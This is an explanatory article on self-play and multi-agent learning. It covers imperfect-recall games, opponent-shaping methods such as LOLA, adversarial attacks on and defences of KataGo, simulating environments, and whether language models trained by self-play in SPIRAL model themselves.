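In a game of *imperfect recall*, a player forgets information it once had. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, point out that several running instances of one program can be treated as one such player, whose instances lack access to one another's information. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) describes the reverse interpretation, in which a forgetful player is a team of copies that act independently.

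Suppose one agent makes both choices in the twin prisoner's dilemma, one after the other, without knowing which one it is making. Its payoff is the first player's reward, so its expected payoff is J(p, p) = 1 + 3*p* − *p*². When choosing, it can consider changing only the current move, as a causal reasoner would, or both moves, as an evidential reasoner would.

Tewolde and colleagues connect these choices to training by proving that the slope of the agent's payoff in the probability of an action equals the expected number of times it faces the decision, multiplied by the expected payoff from taking that action once. The agent averages this payoff over the places it might be, weighting each by how often it visits. Our agent gives equal weight to its two possible positions. At *p* = 0.5, cooperating instead of defecting changes its payoff by −1.5 in one position and +3.5 in the other, averaging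 +1. It faces the decision twice, so the slope is +2, the same as under joint credit.

Joint credit thus gives the same push as the reasoning of an agent that changes one move at a time but doesn't know which player it is. An agent that knew it was the first player would count only the −1.5 and defect. Tewolde and colleagues also prove that the agent that doesn't know its role has no reason to change its strategy exactly where the slope offers no improvement, so gradient methods can search for such strategies.

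These points need not be good strategies. In one of their examples, a forgetful player scores 5 only by going left at one junction and right at the next, but it cannot tell the junctions apart. It can also take a middle path, which scores nothing. If it always takes the middle path, changing a single choice still scores nothing, so the slope is zero and gradient descent does not move. Tossing a coin between left and right at each junction would score 1.25 on average. An update that passes through both copies can get stuck in the same way, because it adds up the effects of changing each copy alone and misses any gain that requires changing both together.

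Finding the best strategy in such games is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared methods for finding strategies that satisfy the weaker condition on slopes. Across 61 test problems, *regret matching*, which favours actions that would have done better in the past, usually found such strategies much faster than gradient descent, with payoffs at least as high. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) had already proved that one variant always converges to such a strategy, though that strategy may still be the middle path.

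## Does it matter if both players learn at the same time?

Simultaneous learning makes training less stable, but frozen copies can cause instability too, so it isn't a sign that the learner is embedded. How the learner affects its opponent matters more. An opponent that learns only from the games it plays is still an ordinary, if complicated, part of the environment. The case for embeddedness is stronger when the opponent's updates use the learner's weights directly, or when the opponent is also trying to anticipate how the learner will change.

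### What a learning opponent changes

Suppose the two players have separate weights and the same update rule, and both update after every batch of games. The reduction to a one-player problem still holds within a batch, because neither player's weights change until the batch ends. Once the weights change, P′ is out of date. Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, call this the moving-target problem. It is a problem because most single-agent methods assume a stationary environment.

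The learner's moves also affect what a learning opponent learns, because the opponent trains on games that include those moves. This can't happen against a frozen snapshot. A robot that charges in every sumo match, for example, teaches a learning opponent to step aside. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, point out that an agent can influence how its environment changes in this way. The ordinary policy gradient ignores this influence, just as it ignores the learner's effect on later snapshots.

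### Frozen, alternating and simultaneous steps

The smallest example has one weight per player. One player sets *x* and tries to make the product *xy* small, while the other sets *y* and tries to make it large. The solution is *x* = *y* = 0, where neither player can gain by changing alone. Each player follows its own slope with a step size of 0.1, so a step lowers *x* by 0.1*y* or raises *y* by 0.1*x*. Both weights start at 1.

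If *y* stays frozen at 1, *x* keeps falling by 0.1 a step, because a lower *x* is always better against this opponent. If the players alternate, *y* responds to the new value of *x*, but if they move simultaneously, each responds to the other's old value.

| Schedule | (*x*, *y*) after 1 step | After 3 steps | Squared distance from (0, 0) after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| *y* frozen | (0.9, 1) | (0.7, 1) | 82, with *x* at −9 |
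| Alternating | (0.9, 1.09) | (0.674, 1.237) | 1.94 |
| Simultaneous | (0.9, 1.1) | (0.671, 1.269) | 5.41 |

The squared distance starts at 2. With simultaneous steps it grows by 1% every time, and so by a factor of about 2.7 over 100 steps, because for any step size η

$$(x-\eta y)^2+(y+\eta x)^2=(1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2)$$

*A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) uses this example to explain why it is hard to train one network to make realistic images while another learns to spot the fakes. With infinitely small steps, the two weights would circle the solution at a constant distance. Each real step follows the tangent and ends slightly outside the circle, so a smaller step size slows the weights' movement away from the solution but never stops it.

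Alternating steps avoid the drift. In *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019) prove that taking turns keeps a certain quantity constant. In this example, that quantity is *x*² + *y*² − 0.1*xy*. It stays at 1.9, so the squared distance from the solution stays between 1.81 and 2. The weights never reach the solution, but their average over time approaches it.

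While *y* is frozen, the slope for *x* is constant, so ten steps of 0.1 amount to one step of 1. With alternating steps, the weights in this game stay bounded only if the steps are smaller than 2. They therefore stay bounded if each player freezes while the other takes 10 steps, but with 30 steps, which amount to one step of 3, the distance eventually grows almost sevenfold per round.

A learner that plays its own snapshots does even worse. Give each player two weights, and let the learner's payoff be u₁v₂ − u₂v₁, where *u* is the learner and *v* is its opponent. This game is symmetric and zero-sum, and its solution is again at zero. If the program makes a new snapshot after every step of 0.1, the learner follows the same outward spiral as in simultaneous play. If it keeps each snapshot for ten steps, the squared distance from the solution doubles over those ten steps instead of growing by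 about 10%. Each problem the learner faces is stationary, but the series of problems is less stable than before. An opponent pool that keeps older snapshots can help, as it did in rock-paper-scissors.

Gidel and colleagues study another remedy, *extrapolation*, in which both players take a trial step, measure their slopes at the new point, and then use those slopes to step from where they started. In the *xy* game, this shrinks the squared distance by about 1% a step, from 2 to 0.74 after 100 steps.

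### Learning with the opponent's next update in view

Extrapolation anticipates where the opponent will be. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, went further and trained each player to influence where the opponent will go. Their method is known as LOLA. An ordinary or *naive* learner with weights θ¹ tries to increase its expected return V¹(θ¹, θ²) against the opponent's present weights θ². A LOLA learner tries to increase its return after the opponent's next update:

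$$V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2),\qquad \Delta\theta^2=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2)$$

The opponent's update Δθ² depends on θ¹, because the opponent is learning from games against the learner. Foerster and colleagues approximate the new objective by a straight line around the present weights and differentiate it, which gives the update

$$\Delta\theta^1=\delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1+\delta\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1)^{T}\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$$

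Here δ is the learner's step size and η is the opponent's. The term before the plus sign is the naive update. The term after it multiplies how much a change in the opponent's weights would help the learner by how much a change in the learner's weights would alter the opponent's next step.

In the *xy* game with both step sizes at 0.1, LOLA's extra term lowers *x* by a further 0.01*x* at each step, because the opponent raises *y* more when *x* is larger. The other player's extra term likewise lowers *y* by 0.01*y*. Two LOLA learners therefore follow the same path as extrapolation and spiral inwards.

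Joint credit led both players to cooperate in the single-round prisoner's dilemma, but LOLA, which takes the opponent's learning into account, makes the learner defect slightly sooner than naive learning does. When both players cooperate half the time, the naive slope is −1.5, and the learner would gain 3.5 from each unit of extra cooperation by its opponent. But the opponent's own slope is −1 − *p*, so the opponent moves towards defection faster the more the learner cooperates. This adds −3.5η to the learner's slope, which brings the total to −1.85 when η is 0.1.

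Cooperation becomes possible when the game repeats and each player can respond to the other's last move. Foerster and colleagues gave each player five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Each player's payoff was −1 if both cooperated and −2 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 0 and the other player got −3. In this game, a learner can make cooperation the better choice for its opponent by copying the opponent's last move, a strategy called *tit-for-tat*.

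Over 50 training runs with exact gradients, pairs of LOLA learners played tit-for-tat 81% of the time and averaged −1.06 per round. Pairs of naive learners played it 21% of the time and averaged −1.98, close to the score for constant defection. When the players had to estimate the gradients from sampled games, LOLA pairs played tit-for-tat 66% of the time and averaged −1.17.

| Pairing | Average reward per round |
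|---|---|
| Naive against naive | −1.99 each |
| LOLA against naive | −1.28 for LOLA, −1.54 for naive |
| LOLA against LOLA | −1.04 each |
| LOLA against a learner that expects LOLA | −1.14 for LOLA, −1.17 for the other |

Either of two naive learners would gain by switching to LOLA, and a LOLA learner would lose by switching to a rule that treats its opponent as a LOLA learner. Foerster and colleagues take this as early evidence that it is stable for both players to use LOLA, at least among gradient-based rules.

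"Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" (LOLA) also tests a harder game, in which a red and a blue agent collect coins on a grid. An agent earns a point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses two points. Naive learners took any coin they could reach. LOLA learners took their own colour about 80% of the time when each had access to the other's weights, and about 60% when they had to estimate those weights from the other's moves.

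### Is a model of the opponent's update a model of one's own?

When two copies of a learner train against each other, each uses the update rule that the other needs to predict. If both are naive learners, an accurate description of the opponent's update also describes the learner's own. LOLA's formula describes the opponent as a naive learner, but a LOLA learner adds a term to the naive update. If its opponent is a copy, that opponent adds the term too, but the formula's description leaves it out.

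In the *xy* game at (1, 1), the LOLA learner that controls *x* predicts that *y* will rise by 0.1. It actually rises by 0.09, because the other player also corrects for the learner's next step. The 0.01 error is exactly the opponent's LOLA correction. The formula assumes that the opponent makes no such correction, so it is inconsistent for both players to use it.

The obvious fix is to have each player expect a LOLA opponent, then an opponent that expects a LOLA opponent, and so on. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher et al., 2022) shows that this series may not converge. In one of its games, each player tries to make its own weight, *x* or *y*, large while keeping the square of *x* + *y* small. With both weights at 0 and a look-ahead rate of 1, a naive learner takes a step of 2 and a LOLA learner a step of 6. The next two levels take steps of 14 and 30, and the size keeps roughly doubling. At a rate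 of 0.1, the series converges.

Willi and colleagues therefore look for update rules that are right about each other from the start. Writing *L* for the loss that each player wants to reduce and α for the look-ahead rate, they call two update functions *consistent* if

$$f_1=-\alpha\nabla_1 L^1(\theta_1,\theta_2+f_2),\qquad f_2=-\alpha\nabla_2 L^2(\theta_1+f_1,\theta_2)$$

for all weights. Each player's step is then the right LOLA step given the other player's real step. They trained a pair of neural networks to satisfy the two equations. For two copies in a symmetric game, an *f*₂ that describes the opponent correctly can be the learner's own rule with the roles reversed. This is as close as these methods come to a learner whose model of its opponent is also a model of itself.

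Consistency makes learning steadier. In the *xy* game with a rate of 2, Willi and colleagues' version of LOLA multiplies the squared distance from the solution by 53 at every step, while the consistent rule cuts it to about 6%. But consistency doesn't determine what two copies will do. In the game where the series did not converge, one consistent pair of rules lowers both weights from 0 to −2 and another raises both to 1. Even the information that an opponent is an exact and consistent copy isn't enough to predict which of the two will happen.

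Consistency also did not eliminate the LOLA behaviour that earlier work had called "arrogant", in which each player acts as if it could shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped. Researchers had attributed this behaviour to the false assumption about the opponent, but Willi and colleagues found that it persists when the assumption is true. They describe it as a fundamental open problem for the approach.

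None of these methods uses the fact that the opponent is a copy. The extra term contains the opponent's weights, returns and presumed update rule, so an unrelated opponent with the same three would produce the same update. The engineers also wrote the model of the opponent's learning into the update rule, so the policy that plays the games need not represent its opponent's learning or its own. If a LOLA learner reasons as an embedded agent to any degree, that learner is the weights and the update rule together.

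### Learning to influence an opponent by watching it learn

A policy can learn that its opponent is learning if its memory covers many games. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues trained a network on long series of games against naive opponents, which updated their weights after every batch. The network remembered the whole series and was updated only at the end. It could therefore learn how its behaviour in early games changed the opponent in later ones, without being given the opponent's learning rule.

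Assigning credit is difficult because a naive opponent learns from a batch of *B* games played in parallel. A single move affects the opponent's update only slightly, but that update affects all *B* games. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues credit a move with the remaining rewards of its own game, divided by *B*, plus the later rewards averaged over the whole batch. They add up the contributions of all moves without averaging over the batch, since averaging would make the effect on the opponent vanish when batches are large. An earlier method that gave too much weight to the current game led the same network to defect.

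The training produced *extortion*, which in the repeated prisoner's dilemma means cooperating just enough that the opponent does better by cooperating more, while keeping the larger share of the gains. When two players that had each learned to extort naive opponents trained against each other, they became cooperative, because each pushed the other to cooperate. Mixed groups of naive and learning-aware players also reached cooperation. Groups of only learning-aware players that hadn't first practiced against naive opponents could not escape mutual defection.

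These results also explain when LOLA's false assumption does harm. A LOLA learner can be set to predict several of its opponent's naive updates instead of one. With few predicted updates, the imagined opponent stays close to the real one and the players learn to cooperate, but with many, it drifts towards a naive learner, which the real opponent is not. When Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues took a policy trained with 20 predicted updates and set a new naive learner against it, the policy extorted the naive learner. The two LOLA players had been trying to extort each other, and both earned little.

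*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) removed the long series of games. Its learners played a 100-round repeated prisoner's dilemma and could see only the history of the current game. Each learner played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed opponent defined by five random probabilities. Learners were not told whom they were facing and had to work it out from the moves.

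Across 10 runs, learners trained this way came to cooperate with each other under two different training algorithms. They ended in mutual defection if they were told who their opponent was, or if the random opponents were removed. Weis and colleagues explain this in terms of *in-context learning*, a network's ability to adapt to what it has seen without changing its weights. Varied opponents make that ability useful, and a player that adapts during a game can be extorted.

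An experiment tested the explanation by training a network only against random opponents and then freezing it. A new learner trained against the frozen network learned to extort it. The new learner's problem was stationary, as it is against any frozen copy with a memory, but the learner still had the same reason to shape its opponent's behaviour as it would if the opponent's weights were changing.

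### When the verdict changes

Naive learning by both players doesn't change the boundary between agent and environment, provided that the players have separate weights and learn only from the games. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues note that the learner's problem becomes a single-agent one again if the other players' learning algorithms stay the same. The opponent's weights become part of the hidden state, and its update rule becomes one of the rules by which the state changes. The substitution test still applies, though the lookup table now needs entries for every history of training games as well as every position.

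In one respect, two separate players learning at the same time fit Everitt, Leike and Hutter's dualistic model better than a learner training against snapshots. The learner affects a separate opponent only through its moves, as the model requires, whereas a snapshot receives the learner's weights directly. Simultaneous updates may make the players spiral outwards forever, but this makes the problem harder without making the learner part of its environment.

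When LOLA has access to weights, each player's update depends on the other's actual weights, so two learners that had made identical moves could push their opponents in different directions. With snapshots, this can happen only when the program saves a copy, but here it can happen at every update. If each player instead estimates the opponent's weights from its moves, the actual weights affect the opponent only through those moves. In the coin game, the version that used estimates was less cooperative than the one with access to weights.

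Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues also describe a formulation from earlier work in which the learner's own weights are part of the environment's state. The agent is then a higher-level policy that acts by choosing the next weights, taking into account how the other players will respond. Choosing weights is an action in this formulation, unlike copying them into a snapshot. The agent still has a boundary, but it encloses only the higher-level policy, and the network that plays the games is outside it.

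If the opponent is also learning-aware, a player can no longer treat the opponent's learning as a fixed rule, and the single-agent description fails. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues attribute the defection in groups of purely learning-aware players to this, because those players cannot watch one another learn and so face a non-stationary problem again. In the later work on embedded agents, Meulemans and colleagues argue that each player would have to predict an opponent that is predicting it in turn, which requires a world model that includes the player itself. Two learning-aware copies training at the same time would each be in Emmy's position. LOLA avoids this difficulty by assuming that the opponent is naive, and the mixed groups avoid it by including some opponents that are.

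## Do systems trained by self-play model themselves?

Some systems trained by self-play model themselves in a limited sense. AlphaZero, for example, plans with a model of its own current policy, because it uses the same network to suggest its own moves and predict its opponent's. There is no comparable evidence that any such system models how the next round of training will change it.

### Searching with one's own network

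Before each move, AlphaZero runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. The search uses two outputs of AlphaZero's network, a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win from the current position, and it can choose a different move from the one the network prefers. Each walk down the tree is a *visit*, and the number of visits per move measures how much the program searches. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns and plays in much the same way.

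At each position *s* in the tree, the walk takes the move *a* with the highest score

$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

*Q* is the average value found so far for the player whose turn it is, *N* counts visits, and *c* is a constant. *P* is the network's own probability for the move. The program uses *P* on the opponent's turns as well as its own, so the imagined opponent is the learner's current policy. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) points out that this makes sense in self-play, where the opponent really is the same policy.

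These probabilities affect which replies the program examines. Suppose values run from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, *c* is 1, and the network gives one reply a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01. The search has found that the likely reply is worth 0.6 to the opponent, and it counts the unlikely one as 0 until it has tried it. The search will then visit this position about 3,800 times before it tries the unlikely reply. A shorter search will miss that reply even if it is the stronger one.

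The model is only approximate, because a real copy would run a full search of its own before replying, while the imagined copy gets only a share of the learner's visits. Wang and colleagues built a search that simulates the opponent's whole search, which multiplies the computation by the number of visits the opponent makes. If both players make 600 visits, one move could take up to 360,000 network evaluations. If the imagined opponent also simulated its own opponent exactly, the computation would multiply again, and so on without end. Emmy has a larger version of this problem, because she is too small to model her world.

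KataGo also has an output that predicts the opponent's next move. In self-play the opponent has the same weights, so this output learns to predict what the network itself will do as the opponent. The program doesn't use the prediction when it plays. The output is meant to speed up training by giving the network more to learn from each game.

The search also produces information about the next update to the network, but doesn't use it. KataGo and AlphaZero train their networks to imitate the result of the search, so if the network gives a move a probability of 0.5 and the search settles on 0.8, training will push the network's probability towards 0.8. But wherever the same position comes up in the search tree, the simulated opponent still starts from 0.5. The program plans against its current network and doesn't represent the one that training will produce.

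This resembles embedded reasoning because the program predicts part of its world, its opponent's moves, by consulting its own policy. In mirror self-play that prediction is correct. But the program hasn't inferred that it is facing itself. Its designers built the prediction into the search, so it would make the same one about a human, a weaker program or a snapshot from a year ago.

### When the opponent is unlike the self-model

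Wang and colleagues tested KataGo against an opponent very unlike it. They froze KataGo and trained a new network to beat it, much as McDonald and colleagues did to measure exploitability. During search, the new program used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. It therefore had a good model of its opponent, while KataGo still modeled its opponent as a player like itself.

The attacker loses to amateur players, but it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting Wang and colleagues estimate to be much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo searched more, the attacker still won 82% of 50 games at one million visits per move and 72% of 50 games at ten million. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

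An earlier attacker, trained only against a KataGo that didn't search, won more often when it modeled its opponent accurately. Against a KataGo making 8 visits per move, it won 15% of games when it assumed KataGo wasn't searching and 88% when it simulated KataGo's search.

KataGo lost at least partly because it misjudged positions. Expecting its opponent to play too well can't be the whole explanation. In a zero-sum game, a plan that works against the best replies works at least as well against worse ones, so overestimating an opponent should be safe, but only if the program evaluates positions correctly. In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the decisive loss.

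KataGo's developer says in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about later attempts to defend the program, that the positions KataGo misjudges are rare in self-play, so it has too little data to learn them well. On this account, the self-model does harm indirectly, because a network that always plays itself learns about the positions that two such players reach, and a very different player can lead it to others.

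KataGo was easy to defend against a particular attacker. From December 2022, its developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions like those it had been losing. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new network, and the attacker won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move.

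*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two new ones. In the first new defence, the defender trained for nine rounds against a series of attackers, playing 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. In the second, a transformer, the type of network used in language models, replaced KataGo's type of network and was trained from scratch by self-play. The table gives the results for attackers that had trained against the defended program.

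| Defence | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None, 2022 network | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Self-play from selected positions, to May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against successive attackers | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. An attacker that had not taken part in the nine rounds won 81% of games against the final defender at 512 visits per move, but only 4% at 4,096. However, it achieved these results with less than 5% of the defender's computing power.

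The transformer result is the most relevant to self-play. Programs with different origins share the weakness, and one possible cause was the type of network they had in common. Since a different type also fails, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause. They suggest that a network explores little when its opponent matches it in strength and reasoning. This is an argument by elimination, and they leave open that the weakness comes from deep learning in general. A direct test would train the same network with and without self-play and attack both versions.

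These defenders were all frozen while the attackers trained against them, so a defender that lost one game would lose the next in the same way. People repaired them by changing the training data. Tseng and colleagues mention a defence that keeps updating the program while an attacker learns to beat it. That would let the program adapt, though it still wouldn't need to predict its own updates.

The win rates apply to networks from 2022 to 2024. In July 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), the top-ranked human player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start. In the deciding game he focused on territory and avoided aggressive fighting, so he seems to have won by ordinary good play. Shin said afterwards that the program doesn't take desperate risks even when it is behind. A program would behave this way if it expected its opponent to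 reply as well as it would, since a gamble pays off only if the opponent makes a mistake. But Shin's remark is only an impression from three games.

### Environments that simulate the agent

KataGo's self-model is something its designers put into the search. A different approach is to ask whether an environment can reward an agent for knowing itself. Alexander and colleagues designed their simulating environments, which they call *extended environments*, for this purpose. If *x* stands for what the agent receives at each step (an observation and a reward) and *y* for its action, the two kinds of environment are

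$$x_{n+1}=\mu(x_1y_1\dots x_ny_n)\qquad\text{and}\qquad x_{n+1}=\mu(\pi,\,x_1y_1\dots x_ny_n)$$

The ordinary environment on the left takes only the history as input. The extended environment on the right also takes the agent's policy π, so it can run the policy on situations that never occurred.

Mirror self-play fits the definition on the right, because the training program has to run the learner's current policy to produce the opponent's move. One of Alexander and colleagues' examples is a prediction game in which the agent competes against its own policy. Play against a frozen copy fits the definition on the left, at least until the copy is next refreshed.

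Their example of a tempting button makes the difference clear. On a quarter of the turns the agent sees a button, and it gains 1 point for pushing it and loses 1 for not pushing it. On the other turns there is no button, and the agent's action doesn't matter. Instead the environment simulates the agent to find out whether it would have pushed a button. If so, the agent loses 1 point, and if not, it gains 1. An agent that pushes with probability *p* whenever there is a button earns on average

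$$0.25\,(2p-1)+0.75\,(1-2p)=0.5-p$$

per turn. Pushing is always the better action when there is a button, yet the best policy is never to push. The twin prisoner's dilemma in mirror self-play has the same structure.

Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms in this environment for 100,000 steps, and all four lost points. Three averaged between −0.45 and −0.50 per turn, close to the −0.5 of an agent that pushes every button. The best, PPO, averaged −0.24, which is what an agent would get by pushing about 74% of the time. The simulation doesn't affect the real agent, so the agent's observations don't show why it loses points when there is no button.

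If the environment simulated a snapshot instead of the current agent, the learner's choices would not affect the turns without a button, and pushing every time would be right. An environment that contains only frozen copies therefore gives the learner much less reason to examine itself.

To turn this idea into a measure, Alexander and colleagues average an agent's performance over all extended environments that can be computed and whose total rewards stay within fixed limits:

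$$\Upsilon_{ext}(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

*V* is the agent's total reward in environment μ, and *K* is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more, as they do for AIXI. They think a high average takes self-reflection because many of the rewards would seem random to an agent without it. Nobody can calculate the sum exactly, because *K* is uncomputable.

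Most of their examples concern the agent's policy, but one concerns how the agent updates. The environment simulates a copy of the agent with half the learning rate, the setting that determines how much each update changes the agent. It rewards the agent for acting as this slower copy would after the same history. To work out the right action by reasoning, an agent would need to know how its experience had changed it and how the same experience would have changed a slower learner. Knowing its current policy would not be enough.

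They then modified standard learners by adding what they call a *reality check*. Before each action, the modified agent checks whether it would have taken every action recorded in the history. If so, it acts as the original agent would. Otherwise, it repeats its first action from then on. In an ordinary environment the history always contains the agent's own actions, so the check never fails and the two agents behave identically.

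The experiment tested two learning algorithms, DQN and PPO, with and without the reality check. Each learner had to balance a pole on a moving cart while an extended environment added penalties. One environment penalized the learner for acting differently from the slower copy, and the other for acting differently from how it would have acted if all its past rewards had been zero. Each run lasted 10,000 attempts, and the experimenters repeated the experiment ten times. The reality check significantly improved both learners in both environments.

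The improvement doesn't show that the learners came to understand themselves. In the environment that treats past rewards as zero, the history eventually contains an action that the simulated agent would not have taken without those rewards. The simulated agent then fails its reality check and repeats its first action forever. From then on, the environment rewards one fixed action, which any competent learner can discover by trial and error.

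The slower copy also freezes once it finds an action it would not have taken. The learner does better without having to model its own learning rate, because the reality check makes its hypothetical behaviour simple enough that it no longer needs predicting. Alexander and colleagues consider the check itself inherently self-reflective, since the agent has to work out what it would have done at each earlier step. But programmers added the check, rather than the agent learning it through training. Alexander and colleagues also acknowledge that whether the check raises an agent's overall score depends on how one chooses to measure the simplicity of environments.

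### Language models that play themselves

Language models are better candidates for self-modelling, since they can write out their reasoning and may already know a good deal about how AI systems work. *SPIRAL* trains on tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and the three-card game Kuhn Poker. The opponent has the learner's current weights, as in *GameSmith*. *SPIRAL* mentions a related method, Absolute Zero, which generates single-turn coding tasks and gives the model no opponent whose moves it could recognize as its own.

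Each player in *SPIRAL* writes a full response that includes its reasoning, but the program passes only the chosen move to the other player. A prompt tells the model which role it has. The training method doesn't require the model to know that its opponent is a copy. The model could hardly recognize its own style from the moves, since a player chooses among at most nine squares in tic-tac-toe and between two actions in Kuhn Poker.

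In one reasoning sample published in *SPIRAL*, the model seems to treat its opponent as an unfamiliar player. Holding the lowest card in Kuhn Poker, it reviews earlier rounds, concludes that the other player either has strong cards or bluffs consistently, and considers how to exploit this. It infers the opponent's habits from past play without reasoning about what it would do in the opponent's place. *SPIRAL* presents the sample as an example of pattern recognition, so it tells us little about how often the model reasons this way.

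Knowing that the opponent was a copy would help in such a game. In Kuhn Poker, each player puts in one chip and gets one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king. Suppose the model holds the queen and the opponent bets another chip. Folding loses 1 chip, and calling wins or loses 2. If the opponent always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack with probability β, calling is worth

$$2\cdot\frac{\beta}{1+\beta}-2\cdot\frac{1}{1+\beta}=-\frac{2(1-\beta)}{1+\beta}$$

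This is better than −1 when β is above one third. A model that knew it faced a current copy could consider how often it would itself bluff with a jack, and call if that rate was above one third. If its opponent were a snapshot, it would need its bluffing rate from when the snapshot was taken. To prepare for a copy it would meet after more training, it would need its future rate, which it could predict only with a model of its own update.

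The argument that language models can model themselves is that they write by drawing from their own predictions of the next piece of text, so their output is already a forecast of what they will write next. If the opponent is a current copy, the same network would produce exactly the opponent's probabilities when given the game as the opponent sees it. The model therefore has the information it needs in its own weights, and it can work through the opponent's turn in its written reasoning.

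This argument shows that a model could use knowledge of itself against a copy, but not that it does. Any probabilistic policy gives the probabilities of its own next action, even a lookup table for rock-paper-scissors, which nobody would say models itself. To use this knowledge, the model would have to suspect that it faces a copy, imagine the opponent's view of the game, and trust that its own response to that view is a good guide to what the copy will do. The argument also covers only the current policy, since the probabilities a model produces today don't show how an update will change them. In some experiments outside self-play, language models with information about their training have reasoned in writing about how it would change them.

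*SPIRAL* used an automated judge to check 290 games for three patterns of reasoning, none of which was self-modeling: working through cases, calculating expected values and spotting regularities. Late in training, expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of games. Some of these calculations need no model of the opponent. In Kuhn Poker, for example, a player holding the jack should fold to a bet because calling always loses.

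The benefits of self-play don't show self-modelling either. In *SPIRAL*, self-play raised a small model's average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 34.0% to 44.5%, and training against fixed opponents produced smaller gains. A model trained against a fixed Gemini model raised its win rate against it from 0% to 62.5%, while the self-play model won between 51% and 52% of games against its own version from 16 steps earlier. *SPIRAL* attributes the advantage of self-play to an opponent that keeps improving. But the fixed opponents were neither copies of the learner nor improving, so the comparison can't show whether being a copy matters.

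*SPIRAL* reports that without the separate running averages for the two roles, the model gradually stops writing out its reasoning, and its responses shrink from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing. Changing the update rule prevented this, so the experiment shows how an update can change a policy but doesn't test whether the policy can foresee the change.

All three of *SPIRAL*'s training games are zero-sum, so they provide no more evidence than Go does about how a model would treat a copy it could cooperate with. *SPIRAL* leaves cooperative games to future work. Telling a model that it faces a copy and seeing whether it cooperates would not settle whether it models itself. It might cooperate because it expects the copy to reason as it does, or because it has learned from human writing that one should be kind to someone like oneself.

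Kuhn Poker would allow a cleaner test. Experimenters could tell the model that it is playing a current copy of itself and secretly substitute an older snapshot that bluffs less often. A model that relied on knowledge of its own policy would call too often at first, unlike one that judged only by the opponent's moves. Experimenters could also test whether the model can represent its own learning by asking it to predict its bluffing rate after another hundred updates and then carrying out those updates.
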